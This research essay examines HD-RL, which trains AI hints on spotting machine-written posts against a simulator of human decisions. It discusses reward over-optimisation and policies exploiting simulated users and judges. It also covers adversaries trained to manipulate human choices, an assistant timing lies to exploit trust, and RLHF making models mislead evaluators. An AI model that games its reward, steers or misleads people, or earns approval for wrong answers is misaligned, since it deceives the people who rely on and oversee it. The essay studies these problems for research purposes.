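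The method also needs enough records for every combination of situation and help. In the first study, 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the part where help was available, or about 13 for each of the 256 combinations. Most free-text hints have no records, so a model has to predict how people would respond to them, and training will favor the hints that model scores highest.

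## How training exploits the simulator's errors

Some hints get a high predicted accuracy because they help readers, and others because the simulator overrates them. Training favours both kinds, so the hints with the highest predicted accuracy tend to help readers less than predicted, even if the simulator's errors average zero over all hints.

### Picking the best of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight sets of hints for one post, and readers would be right 60% of the time with any of them. Suppose also that the simulator's errors in predicting this accuracy are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The largest of eight such errors averages 1.42 standard deviations, or about 11 points. The highest predicted accuracy therefore averages about 71%, although readers given that set are still right 60% of the time. With 64 sets,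 the highest prediction would average about 79%.

If some hints really are better than others, choosing the top score does some good. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of true accuracy among the sets and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. For the best-scored of eight sets, the average gains over a typical set are

$$\text{predicted gain}=1.42\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2},\qquad \text{real gain}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{predicted gain}$$

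With errors of 8 points and an average true accuracy of 60%, this gives:

| Spread of true accuracy ($\tau$) | Predicted accuracy of the top-scored hints | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 71% | 60% |
| 4 points | 73% | 63% |
| 8 points | 76% | 68% |
| 16 points | 85% | 80% |

An explanation policy differs from this example because people use it on new posts, where no simulator picks out the best hints. Random errors that vary between texts don't carry over, since wording the simulator overrates on one post may be underrated on another. But the policy can learn wording that the simulator overrates on many posts. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy trained against it kept producing apologies, and training collapsed.

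In a subtler case, the simulator could overrate wording in hints that does help readers. Suppose the phrase "carefully balanced" raises predicted accuracy on AI posts by 6 points but real accuracy by only 2. Training would make the phrase more common, and readers would benefit a little. But if it replaced a phrase that raises both by 4 points, predicted accuracy would rise by 2 points while real accuracy fell by 2.

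### HD-RL's predicted and actual accuracy

Shu and colleagues ran a check that can reveal such errors. They used the frozen simulator to score the hints four trained policies had written for the final test, and compared its predictions with the 11,774 decisions readers made with those hints.

| Hints | AI posts, predicted (actual) | Human posts, predicted (actual) | All posts, predicted (actual) | Overall error in points |
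|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 69.4% (60.7%) | 72.9% (66.6%) | 71.2% (63.7%) | +7.5 |
| Simulator trained on Qwen's decisions | 46.8% (48.2%) | 63.1% (61.8%) | 55.1% (55.1%) | 0.0 |
| Own-accuracy reward | 43.1% (48.1%) | 53.4% (61.0%) | 48.4% (54.7%) | −6.3 |
| Preference reward | 40.3% (45.0%) | 61.8% (63.0%) | 51.4% (54.3%) | −2.9 |

The simulator's average error over the eight combinations of policy and type of post is 4.5 points, and Shu and colleagues conclude that it closely tracks people's responses. But with HD-RL's hints, it overestimated people's accuracy by 8.7 points on AI posts and 6.3 points on human posts. It didn't overestimate accuracy by more than 1.3 points for any other combination. HD-RL is the only one of the four policies that was rewarded for high scores from this simulator, so this pattern is what one would expect if training had favored hints whose effect the simulator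 overestimates. Chance variation among readers is an unlikely explanation, because the confidence interval for their accuracy with HD-RL's hints has an upper limit of 65.3%.

The simulator predicted that HD-RL would beat the best of the other three policies by 16.1 points. The real lead was 8.6 points, about half the predicted size.

Selection may not be the whole explanation, because the simulator also underestimated two of the other policies. Its predictions for the four policies range from 48% to 71%, while readers' accuracy ranges only from 54% to 64%, so it may exaggerate how much hints help or mislead people. That would be a milder fault, because a simulator that doubled every difference between hints would still rank them correctly. Training against it would still favour the better hints, and only the forecast would be inflated.

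The existing data could help separate these explanations. Readers made between five and six decisions per post with HD-RL's hints. If they did better on posts where the simulator predicted 80% than on posts where it predicted 60%, its predictions are still useful for the kind of hints the policy now writes. If they did no better, there would be little reason to keep training against it.

These results don't show that more training would make people less accurate. Showing that would require measuring human accuracy at several training lengths, and Shu and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method, after three passes through the training posts. The only earlier comparison is the untrained Qwen, whose readers were 51.2% accurate. Accuracy could still have been rising when training ended, or it could have peaked during the second pass. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference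 between two training lengths, a study would need about 4,000 independent decisions at each length, slightly more than the whole HD-RL group made.

### What happens with longer training

The classic evidence that longer training can do harm also comes from experiments without people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because measuring people's preferences accurately at many points would have taken a great many labels. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's judgements, then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

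For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit fades. The score peaks where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Both constants depend on properties of the proxy, such as its size. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller policies.

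Even if human accuracy followed the same formula, the HD-RL experiment could not locate the peak. The gain is zero at the start by definition, so a single trained policy gives one equation for two unknown constants. Shu and colleagues also don't report how far their policy moved. The 7.5-point gap doesn't show whether training had passed the peak, since a proxy can overstate the gains while the true score is still rising.

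More human data should help, but perhaps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a policy can gain from a given number of pairwise comparisons. In their model, each possible response has an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If people have made $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$, then

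$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. Picking the best of eight random responses corresponds to a divergence of about 1.2, which limits the gain to $1.55\sigma$. A perfect judge picking from eight gains $1.42\sigma$ on average, so the limit is fairly tight.

The limit set by the data rises very slowly as comparisons are added. Going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises it by about 10% if every response suits every prompt, and by about 27% if only one response in a thousand suits a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the starting model doesn't raise the limit but risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

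They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and much smaller proxies fitted to as many as 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory assumes that responses have unrelated rewards, whereas readers' reactions to one hint help predict their reactions to similar hints. It also concerns comparisons rather than decisions, so it can't determine how far HD-RL's policy should move. Still, it suggests that even ten times as many volunteers would not make unlimited training safe.

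### Exploiting simulated users

Similar problems arise when developers train AI assistants on conversations with simulated users. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents for tasks such as booking business trips, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and updates a database. The reward depended on whether the database reached the correct final state. As in HD-RL, the trainers knew the right outcome and used a model only to simulate the person's behaviour.

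In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained two agents with the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the customer. For one agent, a low sampling temperature (0.1) made the customer's replies predictable. For the other, a higher temperature (1.0) made them more varied. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. The researchers then tested both agents with a different model, GPT-4.1, as the customer. On retail tasks, the score of the agent trained with the predictable customer peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The other agent's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. The decline did not appear when DeepSeek also played the customer in the test. The agent had apparently learned habits that worked only with DeepSeek, although no one tested either agent with people.

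In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that a policy can quickly learn to exploit a fixed judge. Their policy was a simulated user, UserLM-2.0, trained to write like a real person. Part of its reward came from a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When they trained this judge only once, the policy reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns.

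The researchers measured the damage by giving the finished conversations to three other detectors. They counted a conversation as natural if at least one of these detectors rated it more likely real than not.

| Training | Conversations that passed as natural |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% |
| With a judge trained once | 11.3% |
| With no reward for naturalness | 42.0% |
| With a judge retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

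Using a fixed judge was worse than using no judge. Retraining the judge prevented this collapse, but the conversations were still recognisable. A new detector trained on the final model's conversations gave them an average 9.4% chance of being real. The equivalent figure was 25.3% for the model before reinforcement learning and 96.4% for real conversations. So retraining the judge can stop the policy from exploiting one fixed set of errors but still leave flaws that a new judge can find.

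Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested assistants with 283 participants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained one assistant with a language model told to act as a user, and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. Training with the role-playing model raised the reward, but participants preferred the resulting assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the assistant trained with the fitted model. Using a larger fitted model improved results on a benchmark of real users' requests, but using a larger role-playing model gave no clear improvement.

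A cooperative simulated user can make an agent look more successful than it is with real users, even before any training. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that the same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the user. They then built a more realistic simulator from human conversations and kept it fixed while training agents with it. When tested with nine other simulated users, these agents averaged 29.5 on a set of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This makes it less likely that the agents had only adapted to one simulator. But all nine test users were models too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage would carry over to people.

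### Limiting the policy's movement

A KL penalty limits movement toward good hints as much as movement toward overrated ones, so a stronger penalty prevents some real improvement as well as false improvement. Take two hints of equal length, one with a predicted accuracy of 80% and one with 60%. At HD-RL's setting, $\beta=0.04$, full optimisation would multiply the ratio of the first hint's probability to the second's by about 1,300. At $\beta=0.4$, it would only double the ratio, leaving much less room both to exploit errors and to learn.

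HD-RL's hints were 7.5 points worse than predicted, even with its penalty. Gul and colleagues used a far smaller coefficient, 0.001, and the main LOGIGEN runs had no penalty, so neither experiment shows how well a strong penalty works. Shu and colleagues could find a better penalty setting by training with several and testing each on people.

Another option is to stop increasing the reward once the policy's score is high enough. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists constrained optimisation among the existing responses to over-optimisation, and Nie and colleagues' 65% cap on win rates for Meta's chat characters had a similar purpose. If HD-RL's reward stopped rising at a predicted accuracy of 70%, training would not favour hints with scores of 90%, which may be the most overrated, over hints with scores of 70%. But a hint with a score of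 70% would still earn the full reward even if its actual accuracy was 50%.

Trainers can also penalise a known fault directly, as HD-RL does with length. The penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the simulator's preference for long hints, but not from using phrases the simulator overrates. Fixing one bias at a time can "redirect optimization pressure" rather than remove it, according to the subtitle of *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

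### Averages and pessimistic bounds

HD-RL's simulator already averages five networks, which helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose each network's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points and the correlation between any two networks' errors is $\rho$. The error of the average then has a standard deviation of

$$8\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{5}}$$

If the errors are unrelated, this is 3.6 points, and the best of eight equally good hints would look 5 points too good instead of 11. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 7.7 points, and the best hint would still look 11 points too good. HD-RL's networks probably make similar mistakes, because they have the same design, take the same internal state of Qwen as input and were trained on the same decisions.

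A pessimistic bound uses the networks' disagreement, which averaging throws away. It scores a hint by the lowest of the five predictions, or by the average minus a charge for their spread. Here are two invented examples:

| Hints | Five predictions | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 69%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 71% | 70% | 69% |
| Unusual wording | 55%, 60%, 75%, 85%, 90% | 73% | 55% |

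Averaging favours unusual hints. The pessimistic bound discourages the policy from writing hints unlike those the networks were trained on, though it may also reject some that would have helped. It doesn't stop the policy from exploiting hints whose benefit all five networks overestimate. Eisenstein and colleagues, in work that Aouad and colleagues cite, found that ensembles of reward models reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

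Without collecting more decisions, Shu and colleagues could check whether a bound would have helped HD-RL. If the five networks disagreed more about HD-RL's hints than about those of the other policies, a bound would have lowered the scores that were too high. If they agreed, all five share the error, and the networks in the simulator need to differ in some other way.

### One base model in two roles

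HD-RL's policy and simulator both rely on Qwen, so they may share blind spots. If Qwen represents two phrasings almost identically but readers find them very different, the simulator can't score them differently, and the policy may not distinguish them either. The simulator may also overrate hints that influence Qwen but not human readers.

Sharing a base model doesn't by itself lead to overestimates. The other three policies in the comparison also started as Qwen, and the simulator's overall predictions for them were accurate or too low. But none of them trained against this simulator, so a shared base model could still make the simulator's errors easier to exploit.

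Researchers could test this by fitting new networks to the same 21,263 decisions, using the internal state of a different open-weight model. If the new simulator predicted about 64% accuracy for HD-RL's hints, the original error would have come largely from Qwen. If it also predicted 71%, the error would more likely have come from the decisions, for instance because few of them involved hints like HD-RL's.

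Several simulators with different base models could also supply the reward during training. Zeng and colleagues suggest this for simulated customers, along with more varied personalities and interruptions. They regard raising the temperature as only a first step. HD-RL's simulator outputs a probability instead of a sampled reply, so changing its temperature would not add variety in the same way.

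### A simulator held back for checking

Developers can also check the policy with a second simulator kept out of training. In the LOGIGEN experiment, only the test with GPT-4.1 revealed the decline. Suh and colleagues tested each of their assistants with simulated users that had not been used to train it. The assistant trained with the role-playing model did much worse with users fitted to human messages. The assistant trained with fitted users also did well with role-playing ones, and it did better in the study with people.

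A second simulator has errors of its own, so a lower score from it may reflect a difference between the simulators rather than exploitation. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept one agent fixed and changed only the model playing the user, and the agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. A clearer warning sign is a second score that falls during training while the first rises.

Some errors leave the score almost unchanged. Jain and Sandhu found that in 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated user had broken its instructions. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked for it. This made little difference to how often the agent succeeded, but in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. An agent trained with such users could become worse at asking questions without its reward dropping, though Jain and Sandhu did not train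 agents to test this.

For HD-RL, the second simulator should use a different base model and be trained on decisions by different readers about different posts, which would leave fewer decisions for training the first. Both simulators would still learn from hints written by GPT, Claude and Gemini, so both could be wrong about the unusual hints that the policy learns to write. If developers used the second simulator to choose among many versions of the policy, they would start to select for its errors too.

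### Testing on people during training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a high reward-model score is not enough and that the final system needs testing with new human judgements. Human tests of explanations would be even more useful if they began before training ended. Developers could save a copy of the policy after each pass and give each copy's hints to different readers, without pausing training.

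A test of this kind needs fairly little data and time. With 1,000 independent decisions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 64% to 58%. Collecting those decisions would take less than a week per copy at the rate at which Shu and colleagues' volunteers made their first 21,263. The new decisions could also be used to refit the simulator.

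Choosing the copy with the best test result brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If five copies were equally good and each was tested on 1,000 decisions, the best result would be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average. Developers who choose this way need another group of readers to measure the accuracy of the copy they keep.

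## Whether the trained explanations inform people or steer them

Even if a simulator predicted people's decisions perfectly, it would be unclear how the hints improved those decisions. The hints might help readers notice evidence about who wrote a post, or they might mainly convey the model's opinion, which readers then follow. HD-RL's reward is the same in either case. The difference matters when the model is wrong or when a reader has to defend a decision to someone else.

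### Which way the hints point

None of the hints state whether a human or an AI wrote the post, but most suggest one or the other. To measure this, Shu and colleagues read 50 sets of hints from each method without looking at the posts and sorted them by the author they suggested. GPT-5.4 then drew up two word lists from the sorted hints. Words such as "typo", "slang" and "emotional" suggested a human author, while "balanced", "polished" and "vague" suggested an AI. GPT-5.4 used these lists and two labelled examples to classify the remaining hints, again without seeing the posts.

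On AI posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's hints suggested an AI author, compared with fewer than 40% for every other method. With the original hints, readers recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the hints suggested an AI author and 37.3% when they suggested a human one. This gap could exaggerate the effect of the hints if posts that look machine-written tend to get both AI-suggesting hints and correct answers. But the posts alone barely helped to predict people's choices, so this probably explains little of the gap.

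These figures are enough to account for HD-RL's results on AI posts. Suppose its hints were exactly as persuasive as the original ones and differed only in how often they pointed the right way. Readers would then recognise

$$0.814\times 65.3\% + 0.186\times 37.3\% \approx 60.1\%$$

of the AI posts. The measured figure was 60.8%. For a method whose hints suggest an AI author less than 40% of the time, the same calculation gives at most 48.5%, and the results for the other five methods ranged from 42.4% to 48.3%. On AI posts, then, training seems to have worked by changing which way the hints pointed, without making them more convincing.

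The direction of the hints explains less of readers' accuracy on human posts. If hints affected readers equally whoever had written the post, readers would press "AI-written" 37.3% of the time even when every hint suggested a human author, so they could be right on at most 62.7% of human posts. With HD-RL's hints they were right on 66.7%, and the confidence interval starts at 64.5%. Unless the later readers differed from the earlier ones, something besides direction helped, possibly better evidence or just stronger wording.

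### One phrase, two descriptions

The policy can often present the same phrase as evidence of either a human or an AI author, because most phrases fit more than one description. In the AI-written post about building a processor for a class, the supposed student mentions Quartus, a chip-design program. HD-RL's hints list this among broad technical references without concrete detail, which suggests an AI, while the policy trained on Qwen's decisions lists it as a specific technical detail, which suggests a person. Both descriptions are accurate, since the post names the program but doesn't identify which step has gone wrong.

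HD-RL's own hints also describe similar material differently from post to post. One human post mentions a recent MBA and a long job search, which the hints call "first-person personal context". An AI post gives the writer's age, country and job in construction, which the hints call "structured self-disclosure". The hints describe the human post's list of certifications as "loosely punctuated" and the AI post's list of courses and bootcamps as "neatly organized".

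The two lists differ a little. A reader can see that the human writer put abbreviations in brackets and ended with "etc.". The same set of hints also quotes a real slip, "and there any" for "are there any". But it is hard to see how a reader could tell structured self-disclosure from the ordinary kind.

Still, readers who can't find any structure can learn something from the word "structured", because it reflects what the policy has inferred about the author.

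### Telling evidence from a hidden verdict

The "Look for" format leaves out the verdict, but training may have put it back, since hints that point to the right verdict earn higher rewards. *When AI Persuades* lists constrained formats among the possible defences against manipulative explanations, but the "Look for" format still left plenty of room for hints to favour one verdict.

The most informative test would look at cases where the hints point to the wrong answer. If readers simply follow the hints, those that suggest an AI author will make them press "AI-written" as often on human posts as on AI posts, but if they check the hints against the post, they should press it less often on human posts, where the cues fit less well. Shu and colleagues report this breakdown only for AI posts. They have released their decision data, so other researchers could classify the hints and calculate the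 breakdown for human posts.

The available half of the results suggests that misleading hints did harm and that many readers didn't notice that the hints were wrong. People did worse on AI posts with hints that suggested a human author (37.3%) than people in the later test did with no hints (45.4%), though these were different groups of readers.

Researchers could also compare the hints with a plain verdict by working out which author each set of HD-RL's hints suggests and showing other readers only that conclusion. If those readers did equally well, the details in the hints would be adding nothing. The outcome is hard to guess, because people in the ComplLLM moderation study did no better with a model's verdict than without help, but did benefit from its signals. Another test, based on the shuffled faces in the loan experiment, would remove the quotations and swap hints between posts where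 they suggest the same author. If accuracy did not fall, the fit between a hint and its post could not have mattered much.

A further test would have readers judge new posts without the hints. Readers who had learned what to look for should keep some of their advantage. The HD-RL experiments did not include this test, and detecting a lasting gain from 50% to 55% would take about 1,600 independent decisions in each of two groups. A negative result would be ambiguous because a hint could inform readers about one post without teaching them to judge the next one unaided, much as a blood test informs a doctor about only one patient.

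### Judging explanations by the decisions they produce

Some researchers would say that none of this matters as long as people make better decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues (two of whom also worked on HD-RL) value an explanation by how much it improves decisions on a specified task. They see no reason to value faithfulness for its own sake, and cite work that found it neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

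The best argument for this position is that other requirements can rule out useful help. Guo and colleagues criticise Fok and Weld's view that an explanation aids decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's recommendation. A note that a model has low overall accuracy doesn't help a doctor verify any particular recommendation, but it may lead the doctor to rely more on a physical examination and so make a better decision. Likewise, someone who would rather be right 64% of the time than 50% has a reason to want HD-RL's hints, however they work.

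The framework also offers a way to measure a hidden verdict. Let $R_X$ be the expected utility of an ideal reader who sees the case, $R_Z$ that of one who sees only the explanation, and $R_\varnothing$ that of one who sees neither and knows only how common each answer is. Then

$$R_X-R_\varnothing=(R_Z-R_\varnothing)+(R_X-R_Z)$$

The first bracket is what the explanation reveals about the answer by itself, and the second is what only the case can add. The first must be fairly large for HD-RL's hints, which suggested the right author for 81.4% of AI posts. Even if they had done so for only half of the human posts, someone who followed them without reading the posts would have been right about 66% of the time. Actual readers, who also had the posts, were right 63.8% of the time. This doesn't prove that readers used the hints as a verdict, but the hints did contain a fairly accurate one that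 they could have followed.

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of older experiments shows that a gain in accuracy reveals little about its cause. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that LIME rated as important raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10). Most of the benefit apparently did not depend on which words were highlighted. An evaluation based only on decisions would count both kinds of highlighting as successes. Such an evaluation may be fine for someone who only wants to spot fake reviews, but it is a poor basis for claiming that people understand what makes a review suspicious.

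### Explanations that people can check

The opposing view is that people need to be able to catch mistakes the trainers did not foresee. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make a strong case for this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, mainly about people who supervise AI agents. They argue that human oversight offers real protection only when people can see for themselves what a system is doing, and that relying on automation erodes the skills oversight requires. The second argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

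With HD-RL, the worry is that readers who get used to following hints won't notice when a new AI model's writing style makes the hints wrong. The reward depends only on the current decision, so it doesn't discourage this reliance. It is uncertain how serious the problem would be, because *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and its evidence of lost skills comes from other kinds of work. The volunteers also started out near chance at recognising AI text, so they had little skill to lose, while a radiologist would have much more.

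People affected by a decision may need to challenge it too. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade decision-makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. One of their examples is a student accused of cheating. The student would have good grounds for a challenge if equally well-supported models disagreed about the case, if the decision rested on incorrect information, or if it overlooked evidence that outweighed the rest, which might include dated drafts of the essay. An explanation that the essay contains "carefully balanced disclaimers" gives the student none of these grounds.

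Faithfulness alone wouldn't solve this problem. Freiesleben and colleagues show that standard explanations, including LIME scores, can at most reveal that a model makes errors somewhere among similar cases. They can't establish that the decision about this student was wrong. A faithful account of why a detector flagged an essay might therefore satisfy an engineer but give the student no better grounds for appeal.

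*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test that researchers could adapt to check whether HD-RL's hints are faithful, which would still be useful to know. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a slightly different one. If the model's explanation is faithful, observers who see it should predict better than those who don't. For the post about leaving construction, researchers could make the list of courses and bootcamps untidy and ask observers whether the policy would now suggest a human author. If the list's neatness had led the policy to suggest an AI author, observers who had seen the hint about neatness should predict more accurately.

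Whether hints that lean toward an answer are manipulative depends on the definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and respects people's autonomy, with manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. HD-RL's developers were trying to help readers, so the hints don't clearly count as manipulation under this definition. However, the reward doesn't favour reasoning over other ways of getting readers to press the right button. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) warns that rewarding effective influence creates an incentive to replace rational persuasion with something that works better.

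Klenk also examines the popular idea that manipulation must be hidden, and asks whether the hidden part must be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message came about. The description on Shu and colleagues' website told volunteers that a hint would help them decide, but did not mention that the hints might lean toward one answer. An added sentence could disclose this and state how often the favored answer is correct. Readers might then respond to the hints differently, so researchers would need to collect new decisions for the simulator from people who had read that sentence.

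Which view matters more depends on the situation. When someone is privately guessing about a forum post, hints that make them right more often are hard to object to. But a lecturer who accuses a student has to give reasons, and a hint that works only by pushing the lecturer toward an answer doesn't provide any.

### Models of people used against them

Fitting a model to people's decisions and then training against it also works for harmful targets. Li and Yin showed this with altered explanations, and participants didn't seem to notice the alterations. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already used the method in three games that involved no explanations. For each game, they fitted a recurrent neural network to recorded human play, then used reinforcement learning to train a second model, the adversary, to influence the first. They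 tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

In the first game, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to assign the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that square. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, although equal rewards might suggest 50%. The adversary achieved 76.4% against the fitted model, so the model overstated the adversary's success by about 6 points, much as HD-RL's simulator overstated readers' accuracy.

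The human data mattered here too. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on a standard learning algorithm instead of a model of people, and it achieved only 58.1% against the model fitted to human play.

In the second game, players pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one. The 139 players who saw the symbols in an order chosen by the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order and received no information about how each player was responding.

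The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the player receives 20 units of money and can pass some to a partner. The amount passed triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible in the partner's role and another to make the two sides' earnings equal. In tests on new players (209 and 155 people), the selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the fair one or a partner that made random repayments, and the fair one left a significantly smaller gap between the two sides.

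None of these adversaries had to tell players anything false. In the first game, for example, each square gave the reward the adversary had assigned to it before the player chose. So checking that every hint is true can't rule out that the explanations steer people.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, tested a similar attack on groups. They had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, team members divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answers they trusted, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave correct answers 75% of the time. For the last fifteen, it decided when to give wrong answers by using a model of how the team's trust would change.

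When this model was a neural network fitted to human data (13 teams), scores fell significantly compared with the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). With a simpler model based on psychological theory (12 teams), the fall was not significant (p = 0.12). Comparing early and late rounds can't show how much modelling trust contributed, because an assistant that made more random errors would also have lowered scores. The more informative comparison is between the two attacks, which differed significantly (p < 0.05). This suggests that a better model of people makes an attack more harmful, although the attacks also had somewhat different rewards.

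Teams gave the assistant fewer points as its mistakes added up, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the teams became suspicious only after significant harm. These teams learned the correct answer after every round, while people who supervise AI on harder problems may never find out what the correct answer was.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Without correct answers, trainers can't calculate HD-RL's reward. They can still predict whether a person will approve of the AI's answer. Suppose the AI is right in a share $q$ of cases, and reviewers approve a share $t$ of its right answers and a share $f$ of its wrong ones. Then

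$$\text{approval}=q\,t+(1-q)\,f$$

Approval can rise because the AI is right more often or because reviewers accept more of its mistakes. Here is an invented example of each:

| | AI's answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approval | Reviewers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% | 76% |
| The AI becomes more accurate | 84% | 80% | 30% | 72% | 78% |
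| Its explanations become more persuasive | 60% | 80% | 60% | 72% | 64% |

Trainers who measure only approval would see the same 12-point improvement in both cases. A perfect simulator would not help them distinguish the two, because it would predict 72% approval in both.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provided experimental evidence in 2024 that training a model on human approval can make evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers without making the model better at the tasks. More recent findings suggest that the problem remains. Mitchell and colleagues describe one study in which people preferred and trusted models that validated them too readily. In another, people gave favourable ratings to real conversations with Claude that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. A simulator fitted to such ratings would reward responses that have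 the same effects.

Experts who review AI work take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These habits save time and are often reasonable. But a simulator fitted to the developers' approvals would learn the same habits, and training against it would favour plans that read well and code that passes the tests, whether or not the code works.

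One way around the missing labels is to create cases where the trainers know the answer because they planted it. Guo and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and asked a judge to work out which kind of model it was looking at. As explanations, the judge received descriptions of the features that mattered most inside the model. A single feature did not improve the judge's accuracy, and five improved it by 4 percentage points. An ideal reader would have got nearly all the available information from three, so better explanations might have helped the judge considerably. (The judge was a version of Qwen prompted to stand in for a person, so human reviewers might respond differently.)

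Researchers could use planted flaws like these as the labels for HD-RL and train a policy to write explanations that help reviewers find them. But accidental flaws may look different from planted ones. To test whether the explanations also help with accidental flaws, researchers would need cases where someone has already found the flaws by other means.
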